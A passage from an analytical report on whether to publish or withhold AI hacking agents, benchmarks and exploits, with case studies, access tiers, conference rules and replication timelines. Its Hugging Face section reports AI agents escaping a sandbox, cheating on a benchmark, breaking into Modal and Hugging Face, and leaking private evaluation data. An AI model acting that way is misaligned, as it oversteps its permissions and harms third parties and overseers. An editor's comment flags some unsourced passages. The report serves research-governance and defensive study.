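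ESET issued a correction on 3 September, after the researchers contacted it. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* gives the delay before the correction as two days rather than eight, perhaps because the two sides spoke before ESET updated its page. ESET still maintained that this was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That description of the program is defensible, but a reader could easily take it to mean that criminals had made the program.

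Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* because it got people talking about defences against a threat that nobody had shown before. He may be right that the publicity helped, and there is no sign that anyone used the program in an attack. But the team had not planned this benefit, and for about a week security staff had reason to worry about a nonexistent criminal group.

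The upload also undermined the team's decision to withhold scripts and other supporting material, which Raz said they had kept back in case attackers used them, because at least one outside company had the program itself. According to Raz, none of the major antivirus products had detected it. The statement that no usable samples were released may be accurate if, as iTnews reported, the prototype didn't work outside the laboratory, but it omits the most important fact about the release, that an outside company had the program.

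Including the university's name and a contact address in the file would probably have prevented the confusion. Criminals could forge these details, but ESET could have checked them with one email. The team could also have warned the main security companies about the test. Neither step would have made the paper less informative.

Criminals probably did not get the idea from the paper. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had already used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

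### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym with their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and shared information between runs that should have been separate. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Some looked for solutions to the tasks on outside services. They took over part of a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and then broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data.

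Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and it notified the police. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company admitted its part on 21 July.

Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that when Hugging Face investigated the attack, the commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the records because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open Chinese model instead. Restricting a dangerous capability to approved users can therefore hurt defenders who need it urgently and haven't applied in advance.

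Bloomberg interviewed ExploitGym co-author Jingxuan He for The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm*. He said his team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built a way to detect them, but earlier models had cheated only inside the sandbox. He wanted stricter testing and more secure software, and eventually mathematical guarantees that an AI could not exploit a given program.

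Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret. Hugging Face has an interest in this view because its business depends on sharing models, but the incident gives him some support, since the model that finally helped his staff was an open one.

### What the incident implies for releasing benchmarks

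The immediate failure was in how companies contained their models. Keeping ExploitGym private would not have made OpenAI's sandbox more secure. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

Releasing a benchmark, however, lets many more people run it, and its authors can't check how safely they do so. The application at Modal was running CyberGym, the Berkeley group's older benchmark. He didn't know who had set up that copy, but said its owner had left it open to anyone on the internet. Authors could publish minimum isolation standards with the code, though they would have little power to enforce them. They could also run the hardest tasks for others on their own secure service. They would then control the isolation, but the service would cost money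 and make the benchmark harder for outsiders to inspect.

Publishing the scoring rules prolonged an attack, an effect that is harder to plan for. After getting online, some of OpenAI's agents read ExploitGym's paper and code. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they learned from the paper that a flag counts only if the agent exploited the intended flaw, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the test didn't apply this rule, so continuing could not have improved their scores.

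Outsiders found errors in CVE-Bench's grader because it was public. OpenAI could have kept its agents from reading ExploitGym's code by containing them properly, so their access to it isn't a good reason to keep graders secret. But benchmark developers should now assume that a capable model may read everything they publish about the test.

Authors should also assume that a model may look for what they don't publish. During the incident, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Withholding answers keeps them out of a model's training data, but it also gives the model an incentive to break into systems that might hold them. An ordinary university server may no longer be secure enough to store them.

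Tasks that may be impossible made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet those accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. ExploitGym doesn't have a full set of solutions, so testers can't know which tasks to remove. Giving credit for a well-supported conclusion that a flaw can't be exploited would give agents a legitimate way to stop, although graders would find such an answer much harder to check than a flag.

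### Have attackers used academic work?

None of these three cases involved a criminal. Evidence about real attackers comes mainly from AI companies, security firms and governments. In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. Lin and colleagues cite the campaign as a sign that attackers were already using AI. The spies can't have used the public version of ARTEMIS, because Stanford released it the following month.

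A year later, such attacks had become common enough for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to issue general advice in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. The agency attributed their low cost mostly to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers were faster, more persistent and more thorough, but "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

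Only three weeks earlier, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, had written that experts were finding many more vulnerabilities but had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both accounts could be right if attackers had switched to AI without increasing the total number of attacks. Officials may also take a couple of months to recognise a trend.

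The NCSC's statement is relevant to the marginal risk from AI. If attackers are exploiting old weaknesses with familiar tools, AI has mainly let them do more of what they could already do. That can still cause serious damage. A password left in the wrong place might once have gone unnoticed for years, but the agency warned that an agent can find it in minutes.

### A tool that attackers did adopt

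ARTEX, which has no known connection with ARTEMIS, was the framework the NCSC was seeing most often. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it within weeks. gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026) summarises an FBI notice that traces the attacks back to at least August and lists targets from hospitals to semiconductor companies.

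In early October, after attackers had targeted at least nine South Korean banks, the developer of Artex AI stopped releasing its code, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still distributing copies. The security company ThreatBook also discontinued the open version of its tool, CyberStrikeAI, in November because attackers had abused it, but independent copies are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

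Neither tool is known to come from a university, but they show what can happen when someone releases a complete, working agent. Attackers may adopt it before the developer notices, and copies remain after the developer withdraws it. It therefore makes sense for authors who are unsure about publishing to wait, since they can still publish later.

Companies also can't solve the problem by banning the attackers' accounts. Vehent (2026) notes in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the ARTEX attackers used mid-tier open models, which they could run on their own machines.

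How much harm the release of ARTEX added is less clear. Cisco Talos thinks the open release "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups. But the NCSC named five other frameworks that attackers were using and observed that "different tools come and go". If ARTEX had never been released, some of the same people would probably have attacked the same targets with other tools, perhaps more slowly.

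### Why the missing link is weak evidence

There seems to be no documented attack in which criminals or spies used a university's hacking agent. The six frameworks the NCSC named don't include ARTEMIS or the New York University prototype. The evidence only weakly supports the conclusion that academic publication has done no harm, or that withholding has worked.

How much the silence means depends on how likely it is that anyone would have noticed. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the evidence, that attackers have used some piece of academic work, and let *d* be the probability that such use would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the probability falls to

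*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 50%. If *d* is 80%, finding nothing reduces the probability to about 17%. If *d* is 10%, it falls only to 47%.

*d* may be fairly high for a complete tool that many people use. Security companies publicly identified ARTEX within about three months of its release. ARTEMIS has been public for a year, so if attackers had adopted it as widely, somebody would probably have reported it. A single careful group could still have used it unnoticed. Vehent explains that the security company CrowdStrike recognised ARTEX from files it had recovered from the attackers' own servers, and investigators can't count on obtaining such files.

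*d* is close to zero for an idea. An attacker who reads that a team of agents works better than one and then writes his own code leaves nothing traceable to the paper. ARTEX has a planning agent that divides a job among worker agents, much like the Illinois group's system from June 2024. If Autumn-27 got the idea from the Illinois paper rather than from one of the idea's many other sources, nobody else is likely to find out.

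Investigators also have little reason to find out what the tool's developer had read, because it doesn't matter to their job of warning potential victims and helping them block an attack.

The record also doesn't show that withholding agents helped. The Illinois group withheld its agents and Stanford released ARTEMIS, and there is no known attack using either. Withholding may have been unnecessary, or it may have prevented attacks with the Illinois agents while attackers preferred other tools to ARTEMIS.

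Even a documented link between a paper and an attack would not show how much harm the paper did, since the attacker might have managed just as well without it. It would show that someone found the material worth using. Authors could make such links easier to detect by putting distinctive, harmless text in the code they release, and different text in each copy they send out on request. A skilled attacker would remove it, but many people who download a ready-made tool probably wouldn't.

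## Who decides what is withheld

OpenAI asked the Illinois group to keep its prompts private, so the decision to withhold them was no longer entirely the group's. Other authors answer to a conference that wants their code or to an ethics board that considers only study participants. Contracts and written rules are better evidence of how much choice authors had than the sentence or two of explanation most of them give.

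### Why a company asks for silence

If a university group publishes a prompt that gets a company's model to break into websites, criminals can use it the same day, while the company may need weeks to retrain the model or adjust its filters. It is therefore sensible for the company to ask the group to wait. But publication would also let journalists reproduce the result and competitors show it to customers, so a company that cared only about sales would make the same request.

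The terms of a request give some clues to its motive. A company worried about safety has little reason to stop established researchers elsewhere from seeing the prompt, and it should drop the request once it has retired the model. OpenAI's April 2024 request concerned release to the broader public, which fits a safety motive reasonably well. Its wider request in June, whatever the motive, made it harder for other scientists to check the work.

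OpenAI's current contract for security work allows it to take any action it considers necessary to preserve "the safety, security and integrity of the Services or its business", including suspending a customer's access without a refund.

### Who gets the less restricted models

For hacking, OpenAI and Anthropic now offer something close to the managed access that Kang suggested in 2024. OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as a pilot, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes one level for ordinary users and two for approved ones. The company has since renamed the approved levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when it introduced the three levels described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

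| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work such as analysing malware |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws |
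| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, and research on the most severe techniques |

Access to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Daybreak Red. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that the company fears the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if malicious users obtained it. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that an early project with the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity.

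It isn't obvious which access tier fits a university laboratory. A doctoral student who wanted to repeat the April 2024 experiment with a current Claude model could apply alone for Defense Access and should hear back in about two days. That would let her confirm that a flaw is real, but Anthropic puts writing exploits in the Red Team tier, which her university would have to apply for.

Universities may apply as organisations, but the list of evidence for Red Team Access has entries for companies' in-house testers, security firms and government teams, and none for research laboratories. The nearest is probably the in-house entry, which requires proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. The university would also have to confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its team uses. A large university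 with a helpful IT department could probably meet these requirements, but a small one might not, and meeting them doesn't guarantee approval.

Even then, approval ordinarily covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent searches for flaws that the researcher reports to the owner. Exploiting 15 old flaws in other people's software, in a sandbox, to measure a model fits neither category. Anthropic may well allow it, but a student planning such a thesis would want to ask first.

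OpenAI's criteria are more open-ended. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, although a few have access as exceptions. OpenAI judges applications on identity, risk and intended use, and on whether the applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Whether a critic of the company's models meets that last criterion might depend on who reviews the application.

### What this does to academic independence

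A researcher who can use a model only with its maker's permission has a reason not to annoy the maker. OpenAI's terms for the programme don't give it the right to approve a paper before publication. But they allow research only if it doesn't "provide actionable assistance for abuse", and a paper with a working exploit in the appendix arguably does. The customer must also pay OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, and the usual cap on a customer's liability doesn't apply. Because of that liability, a cautious university lawyer might recommend withholding an exploit whether or not it was dangerous.

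Anthropic's wording is somewhat narrower. The company can reduce or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. This is a reasonable precaution against criminals, but it lets Anthropic see a group's experiments before the group has published them, which is uncomfortable if the group is investigating Anthropic.

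Wang and colleagues ran *ExploitGym* under both companies' programmes. Universities designed the study, but seven of its 16 authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Anthropic ran the experiments on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored highest, so the universities depended on the company for the study's top result. The paper gives the cost of every model's runs except Mythos Preview's. None of this suggests that anyone altered a result.

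Scientists who want to repeat such a study may find that the model is no longer available. OpenAI already restricts GPT-5.5-Cyber to previously approved customers and will remove it from its API on 1 February 2027. After that date, nobody outside OpenAI would be able to repeat a study of that model, even if the paper included every prompt and all the code.

The restrictions also make companies' own safety figures harder to check. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym surrounded by easy targets that the agent had no permission to attack. According to Riley, in runs without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked these targets 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for the previous model. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested some of the new model's abilities, but a university group without approval can't check the 0.07% figure.

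Verified access is still better than a private request for silence. The conditions are public, so people can criticise them, and an author whose prompt works only on an approved account has less reason to hide it. Letting university laboratories apply, and promising not to withdraw access because of a paper's conclusions, would remove much of the threat to independence with little loss of safety, though neither change would help with open models.

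### Security conferences: explain the harm, release the code

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so conferences can set conditions for publication. USENIX Security, one of the main computer security conferences, changed its conditions during 2026.

USENIX required submissions for its August 2026 meeting to include two appendices of up to a page each. In "Ethical Considerations", authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the possible harms, and justify both doing the work and publishing it. USENIX acknowledged in its guidelines that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical course. In "Open Science", authors had to list the code and data needed to evaluate the paper and make them available to reviewers from the day of submission.

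These two pages conflict for researchers who build a hacking agent. An honest account of who could be harmed is an argument for keeping the code private, while the open-science rule presumes that the code is public. The rules resolved this by letting authors withhold material if they explained why. One accepted reason was "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed".

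That wording suits a flaw better than an agent, which has no repair to wait for. USENIX broadened the exception in its rules for the 2027 meeting, which have governed submissions since August 2026. It now accepts that authors can't share some material publicly because of "adversarial risk", and doesn't mention waiting for a defence. This is more realistic, but it no longer suggests that withholding should end.

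The conference made a bigger change to the ethics appendix, which is now strongly encouraged but no longer mandatory. The open-science appendix is still compulsory, so an author submitting a new attack tool must say where to find the code but need not write anything about misuse. Reviewers still assess the ethics and can reject a paper on those grounds. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little ethical discussion, so that people can concentrate on new or serious risks. But reviewers may disagree about whether hacking agents, which were new in 2024, are now established.

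Making the appendix optional probably means that some papers that need one won't include it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that security papers often treat ethics inadequately because researchers are unaware of what their work could lead to, and researchers who are unaware of this won't volunteer an appendix.

The 2027 rules contain a useful compromise on withheld material. USENIX asks authors to share it with reviewers if at all possible, and to note which parts will stay private. Reviewers must keep the material confidential. Under this rule, the Illinois group could have shown the logs from April 2024 to reviewers, who could then have checked whether GPT-4 had copied its exploits. Readers would still have had to trust the reviewers, but that is better than trusting only the authors.

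In its call for code and data for the 2026 meeting, USENIX said that authors might withhold some material for ethical reasons, such as zero-day exploits, but it still expected them to share whatever else they could. It warned that it would reject accepted papers whose authors didn't share their material and had no satisfactory reason. Happe and Cito found that many papers on offensive agents didn't say whether their material was available, which is now against this conference's rules.

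### Machine-learning conferences

The code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, contains the same tension. Under the 2026 handbook, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use", for example by making users agree to a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. Yet every submission should also include "information sufficient for the reproduction of results described".

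An author who withholds an agent isn't necessarily breaking the rule, because a description of the code may be enough to satisfy it. The handbook encourages authors to submit code that others can run and asks for an explanation if they can't. Its two examples of a good reason are special hardware and software that isn't free. Neither concerns danger, but they are only examples.

The code of ethics also prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this might cover almost any published exploit, so reviewers must be reading it less strictly. Penalties can include revoking a paper's publication.

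Few papers get a close ethical examination. When recruiting ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) explained that they mainly see papers in which an ordinary reviewer has flagged a concern. Only the ordinary reviewers and chairs decide what to accept. ICML, a similar conference, includes terms of use among the legal matters authors should consider and asks them, where appropriate, for evidence that they followed local laws. This guidance could be awkward for work like the Illinois group's, which Kang admitted had technically broken GPT-4's terms.

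A more basic weakness of all these conferences is that they usually see a paper too late to keep its contents from readers. The Illinois papers and the first account of Coscientist appeared online as preprints, and USENIX expressly lets authors post a preprint during review. A conference can still reject a paper that is already public, and its real power is over authors' careers, which may be enough to influence what they post in the first place.

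### Government rules on dangerous biology

The United States regulates some risky biological research through conditions on federal funding. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy on dual-use research of concern and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, to take effect a year later. It required institutions with federal money for the life sciences to identify which proposed experiments on certain pathogens and toxins could have dangerous results. Researchers had to agree with their funder on a plan to reduce the risks of those experiments, including the risks of communicating the findings.

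On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. It also called for a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. The term broadly means work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread.

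Both documents largely left out studies done only on a computer. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The 2025 order defined dangerous research by what scientists do to an infectious agent. Students in the MIT exercises only questioned chatbots about how to obtain a pandemic virus, so the exercises would have fallen outside the mandatory rules even though such studies can produce hazardous text.

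A policy on the life sciences does not cover hacking research. The government can still affect that research through the companies, since it helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. A university group that wanted to study attacks on power grids with the least restricted Claude might therefore need approval from Anthropic, which would decide with the government's advice.

### Why an ethics board may not help

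In the United States, university ethics boards exist to protect the people who take part in research. Under federal regulations, they should weigh the risks to participants but not the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A statement in a paper that a board approved the study may reassure readers, but the approval does not cover those effects. There is a good reason for this limit, since without it a board could block a sound study because its members disliked where the findings might lead.

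The limit also excludes misuse by readers. A board considering the Boston hackathon could have asked whether pretending to be a terrorist would distress the participants, or whether their chat logs might embarrass them, but its remit did not cover whether the published paper would help a real terrorist. A study in which an agent attacks software in a sandbox may have no human participants, which leaves the board nothing to review.

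USENIX told researchers submitting to its 2026 meeting that a review board's approval didn't replace their own analysis, because boards aren't expected to understand security research. The laboratory trial of AI help in biology addressed this gap by setting up its own advisory board with authority over publication. That works if the researchers want advice and can find people qualified to give it.

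### An outside body that holds the data

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues let someone else decide what to withhold. They tested the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders and found that it could miss hazardous proteins that AI had redesigned. They worked with the software's developers on improvements, which raised the detection rate without making it perfect. The study was entirely computational, so nobody made the proteins.

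Publishing all the data could have shown a criminal what still gets through. The sensitive material went instead to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, which sorts it into tiers by hazard and decides who may see it. The usual alternative is for an author to promise to send material on request, as Esvelt did for the hackathon's chat logs.

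| | Author's promise | IBBIS arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges a request | The author | A committee of biosecurity experts |
| On what criteria | Often unstated, such as "legitimate interest" | The applicant's identity, institution and intended use |
| Conditions on the recipient | Whatever the author asks for | A signed agreement, including confidentiality |
| How long it lasts | As long as the author keeps the files and answers email | Provision for another body to take over if IBBIS closes |
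| When secrecy ends | Usually unstated; Coscientist's authors promised only "later versions" | Provision for releasing material once the risk has fallen |

The difference matters most to critics. When the author decides what to withhold, someone who suspects that the study is wrong has to ask the author for the data needed to prove it, and the author can refuse on safety grounds without convincing anyone else. A committee has less to lose if the study is proved wrong. The separation isn't complete in this case, because Alexanian worked for IBBIS, so the organisation that controls access to the data also contributed to the paper. Adding reviewers with no connection to the study would easily fix that.

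Such an arrangement costs money and takes time to set up, so it would be excessive for a two-page prompt that will be obsolete in a year. It suits material that will stay dangerous for a long time and that other scientists need. The hackathon's checklist of routes to a virus meets both conditions, and the logs of an agent attacking flaws that many organisations have yet to patch might too.

Researchers seem willing to accept some outside review, at least in principle. In a 2019 survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, a strong majority wanted machine-learning institutions to assess potential harms before publication (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The survey predates language-model agents, and it is easier to support review in general than to accept a decision to withhold one's own work.

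<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: the supplied pages cover only the companies and the conferences. The passages on US biology policy, the federal rules for ethics boards, Wittmann and colleagues, and the 2019 survey rest on background knowledge and carry no markers. Please check them against the originals, and check whether a replacement for the 2024 policy has appeared since the May 2025 order. -->

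## Whether others could rebuild what was withheld

The effect of withholding an agent can be judged by how long other people took to build something similar, which anyone can look up, since nobody can point to an attack that withholding prevented. If others built one within weeks, withholding it protected very little.

In 2019, OpenAI was delaying the release of the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy to show that a malicious actor could do the same, which they believed made partial publication futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe the episode in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* but don't think it settles whether partial publication is futile. They think the value of secrecy depends on who else could copy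 the work and on what defenders would gain from the details.

### When publication helps defenders

The people who gain most from a dangerous paper are skilled enough to apply its knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who these people are depends on what a paper's authors release. An insight helps experts who would not quite have reached it alone. Code mostly helps less skilled people, because experts who have read the paper can write their own.

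A paper helps defenders if it tells them something new, a good defence exists, and they can distribute that defence easily. Software often meets the last two conditions. A developer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many programs install patches automatically. Biological threats can be much harder to defend against. There is still no vaccine against HIV, so a paper that explained how to make a similar virus would help an attacker far more than a doctor. Physical locks can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

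A hacking agent falls somewhere between software and locks, because developers can patch the flaws it exploits but not the agent itself. It leaves every organisation less time to install patches, so the defence depends on thousands of separate IT departments working faster. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argued that publishing would worsen security for a significant fraction of AI research, and more often than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, not the other benefits of open science.

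They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons like this, all of them publish. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This limits what a timeline of academic papers can prove. If a second university releases an equivalent agent a year after the first withheld its own, the first university's decision achieved little, but withholding might still have worked if the whole field had done it.

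### The first public equivalents

No one seems to have published a rerun of the April 2024 experiment that tests a replacement agent on the same 15 flaws. A rerun would be feasible, since Fang and colleagues named the flaws. Later results all come from other test sets, so the dates below are better evidence than the differences between the scores. Fan and colleagues similarly warn that their own dated list of CVE-Bench scores is not a controlled leaderboard.

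Public hacking tools based on language models existed by April 2024. PentestGPT, from August 2023, helped a person break into practice machines but relied on their instructions and feedback. *AutoPenBench*, an open benchmark from October 2024, included two agents, one of which worked alone. That agent had limited success on both simple exercises and real flaws, and did much better with human help.

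In March 2025 the Illinois group itself published prompts for a version of its team of agents, along with CVE-Bench. It is unknown whether OpenAI had dropped its request for confidentiality.

A clear public equivalent of the April 2024 agent appeared in September 2025. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) presented CVE-GENIE, which produced working exploits for 428 of 841 known flaws, and released its code.

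Research on agents that aren't given descriptions of the flaws also advanced quickly. In the *CyberGym* (2025) experiments, agents found ten previously unreported flaws by accident while trying to reproduce old ones, and 25 more in a deliberate search of 431 projects. These were zero-days in the strict sense, unlike the hidden CVE entries of June 2024, and the researchers disclosed all of them to the software's maintainers. *PenForge* (2026) reports a score of 30% on CVE-Bench without descriptions, more than double the best score in the original CVE-Bench paper.

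By November 2026 researchers were testing ordinary coding products on harder targets. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested three of them on 100 tasks. In each task, the agent received a vulnerable and a patched version of a compiled program, with no description of the flaw. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 exploited the flaw in 20% of the tasks, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 in 6%, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 in none.

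| Date | Work | Result | What outsiders could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | One-day agent, Illinois | 13 of 15 flaws with descriptions, at $8.80 per success | Outline of the agent, prompt on request |
| June 2024 | Team of agents, Illinois | 6 of 14 flaws without descriptions, at $24.40 per success | Outline of the agents |
| October 2024 | *AutoPenBench* | Limited success without human help | Benchmark |
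| March 2025 | CVE-Bench, Illinois | 25% of 40 flaws with descriptions, 13% without | Tasks, graders and prompts |
| June 2025 | *CyberGym* | 35 previously unknown flaws | Benchmark |
| September 2025 | CVE-GENIE | 428 of 841 flaws, at $2.77 per flaw | Code, logs and exploits |
| January 2026 | *PenForge* | 30% of CVE-Bench without descriptions | Unknown |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% of 34 CVE-Bench tasks without descriptions | The model, with safeguards |
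| November 2026 | *CyberBinGym* | 20% of 100 tasks on compiled programs, without descriptions | The coding products it tested |

By this reckoning, a public agent matched the April 2024 agent within 17 months. That is an upper limit on how long withholding could have delayed a capable attacker, because none of these groups was trying to copy the Illinois agent, and academics spend months on evaluation and writing that an attacker can skip. The true delay may have been a few days because, as discussed above, the paper left out so little.

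### Half of 841 flaws

CVE-GENIE starts from a flaw's catalogue entry, sets up the vulnerable software, produces an exploit and writes a program to check that the exploit works. The 841 flaws in its test set became public between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cutoffs of its two main models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Ullah and colleagues included known flaws from that period if the source code was available, and counted it as a failure when the system couldn't get the software running. The Illinois group had left out flaws whose software it couldn't get running. The 51% success rate on this set is therefore more impressive than it looks beside the 87% from April 2024. With 841 flaws, the 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 54%.

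In a smaller test of 60 flaws, the system set up the software for 32 and then exploited 16 of those, or 50%, with one round of feedback. GPT-4 had succeeded in 40% of single runs when people had done the setup. The two rates are fairly close, given that the flaws were different, and much of the system's achievement seems to be doing the setup that used to take people hours. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which security experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws, almost ten hours each.

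The average cost was $2.77 per flaw. If that covers failures as well as successes, the cost of each success was

841 × $2.77 ÷ 428 ≈ $5.44

This is less than the $8.80 of April 2024, and it includes the setup.

The system had access to any exploit included in a flaw's security advisory, so Rohlf's question about GPT-4, whether the agent was copying, applies here too. Ullah and colleagues report that 231 of the 428 flaws on which the system succeeded had no published exploit. That seems inconsistent with their breakdown by type of flaw. Across the 25 most common types, the system succeeded on 178 of 319 flaws with a published exploit (56%) and 117 of 271 without one (43%). But about half of all 841 flaws had no published exploit, so if the 231 figure is right, the system did better overall without an exploit to copy than with one. The paper may have swapped the two groups. Whether or not it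 did, the system produced roughly a hundred or more exploits that were not in the advisories.

The experiments also bear on Kang's idea that security organisations might publish less about each flaw. Ullah and colleagues took 15 flaws that the system could reproduce with full information and allowed it up to three attempts with less information. It still reproduced 11 without the advisories, ten without the patches, and nine with only the short description. Publishing less would have stopped it on at most six of the 15, and people who install patches would have lost the same information. But the 15 were easy cases, and hiding the details might have protected more of the difficult ones.

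### Why they released everything

Ullah and colleagues published the code, logs and exploits. They argued that defenders need realistic flaws to test their tools on, and that the benefit to defenders outweighs the help to attackers. As a precaution, they used only flaws with a public patch, which in their view prevents attackers from using the exploits against anyone.

A patched flaw is still a one-day vulnerability on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch, and the April 2024 paper was about those machines. Releasing exploits only for patched flaws therefore limits the harm but does not remove it. Waiting a while after each patch to release the exploit would have limited the harm further without hindering research much.

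The acknowledgements thank four people at OpenAI for discussions and guidance, but the paper mentions no request from the company to withhold anything. Its system ran on OpenAI's models and did more than the agent whose prompt OpenAI had wanted kept private in 2024. OpenAI may have changed its view, different staff may have held different views, or the company may have decided that such systems had become too easy to build for secrecy to matter.

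### Exploits that also "work" on repaired software

Some of the later successes are probably false. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, examined another team's benchmark, which contained 102 attempts by a language model to reproduce known flaws. In 58 of them, the script named a different flaw from the one in its folder's name.

Chen then ran the exploits against patched software, a check that most papers leave out. An exploit that really uses a particular flaw should stop working once that flaw is patched. He reached a verdict in 30 cases, and in 20 of them the supposed sign of success also appeared on the patched version. One script misused the software in a way that would crash any version. Only two cases passed all of his tests, though many had not been through every test. Chen warns that these figures describe one benchmark, not the whole field.

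CVE-GENIE may have a milder form of the problem. Ullah and colleagues used a second model to criticise each result and examined 50 successes by hand, but they don't describe running the exploits on patched software. If two-thirds of their successes were false, as in Chen's 30 cases, about 143 would remain, still far more than GPT-4's 13 in April 2024. CVE-GENIE's exploits are public, so anyone can run Chen's check on them, but only the Illinois group can run it on GPT-4's, which it never released.

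### Better models or better scaffolds

A newer agent can match an older one's performance because it has a better model or a better scaffold. Of the two, authors can keep only the scaffold private.

Better models seem to account for most of the progress. In April 2024, GPT-4 exploited vulnerabilities using a scaffold with which nine other models exploited none. The penetration-testing agent that Happe, Cito and Wachter described became at least 16 times as successful with newer models.

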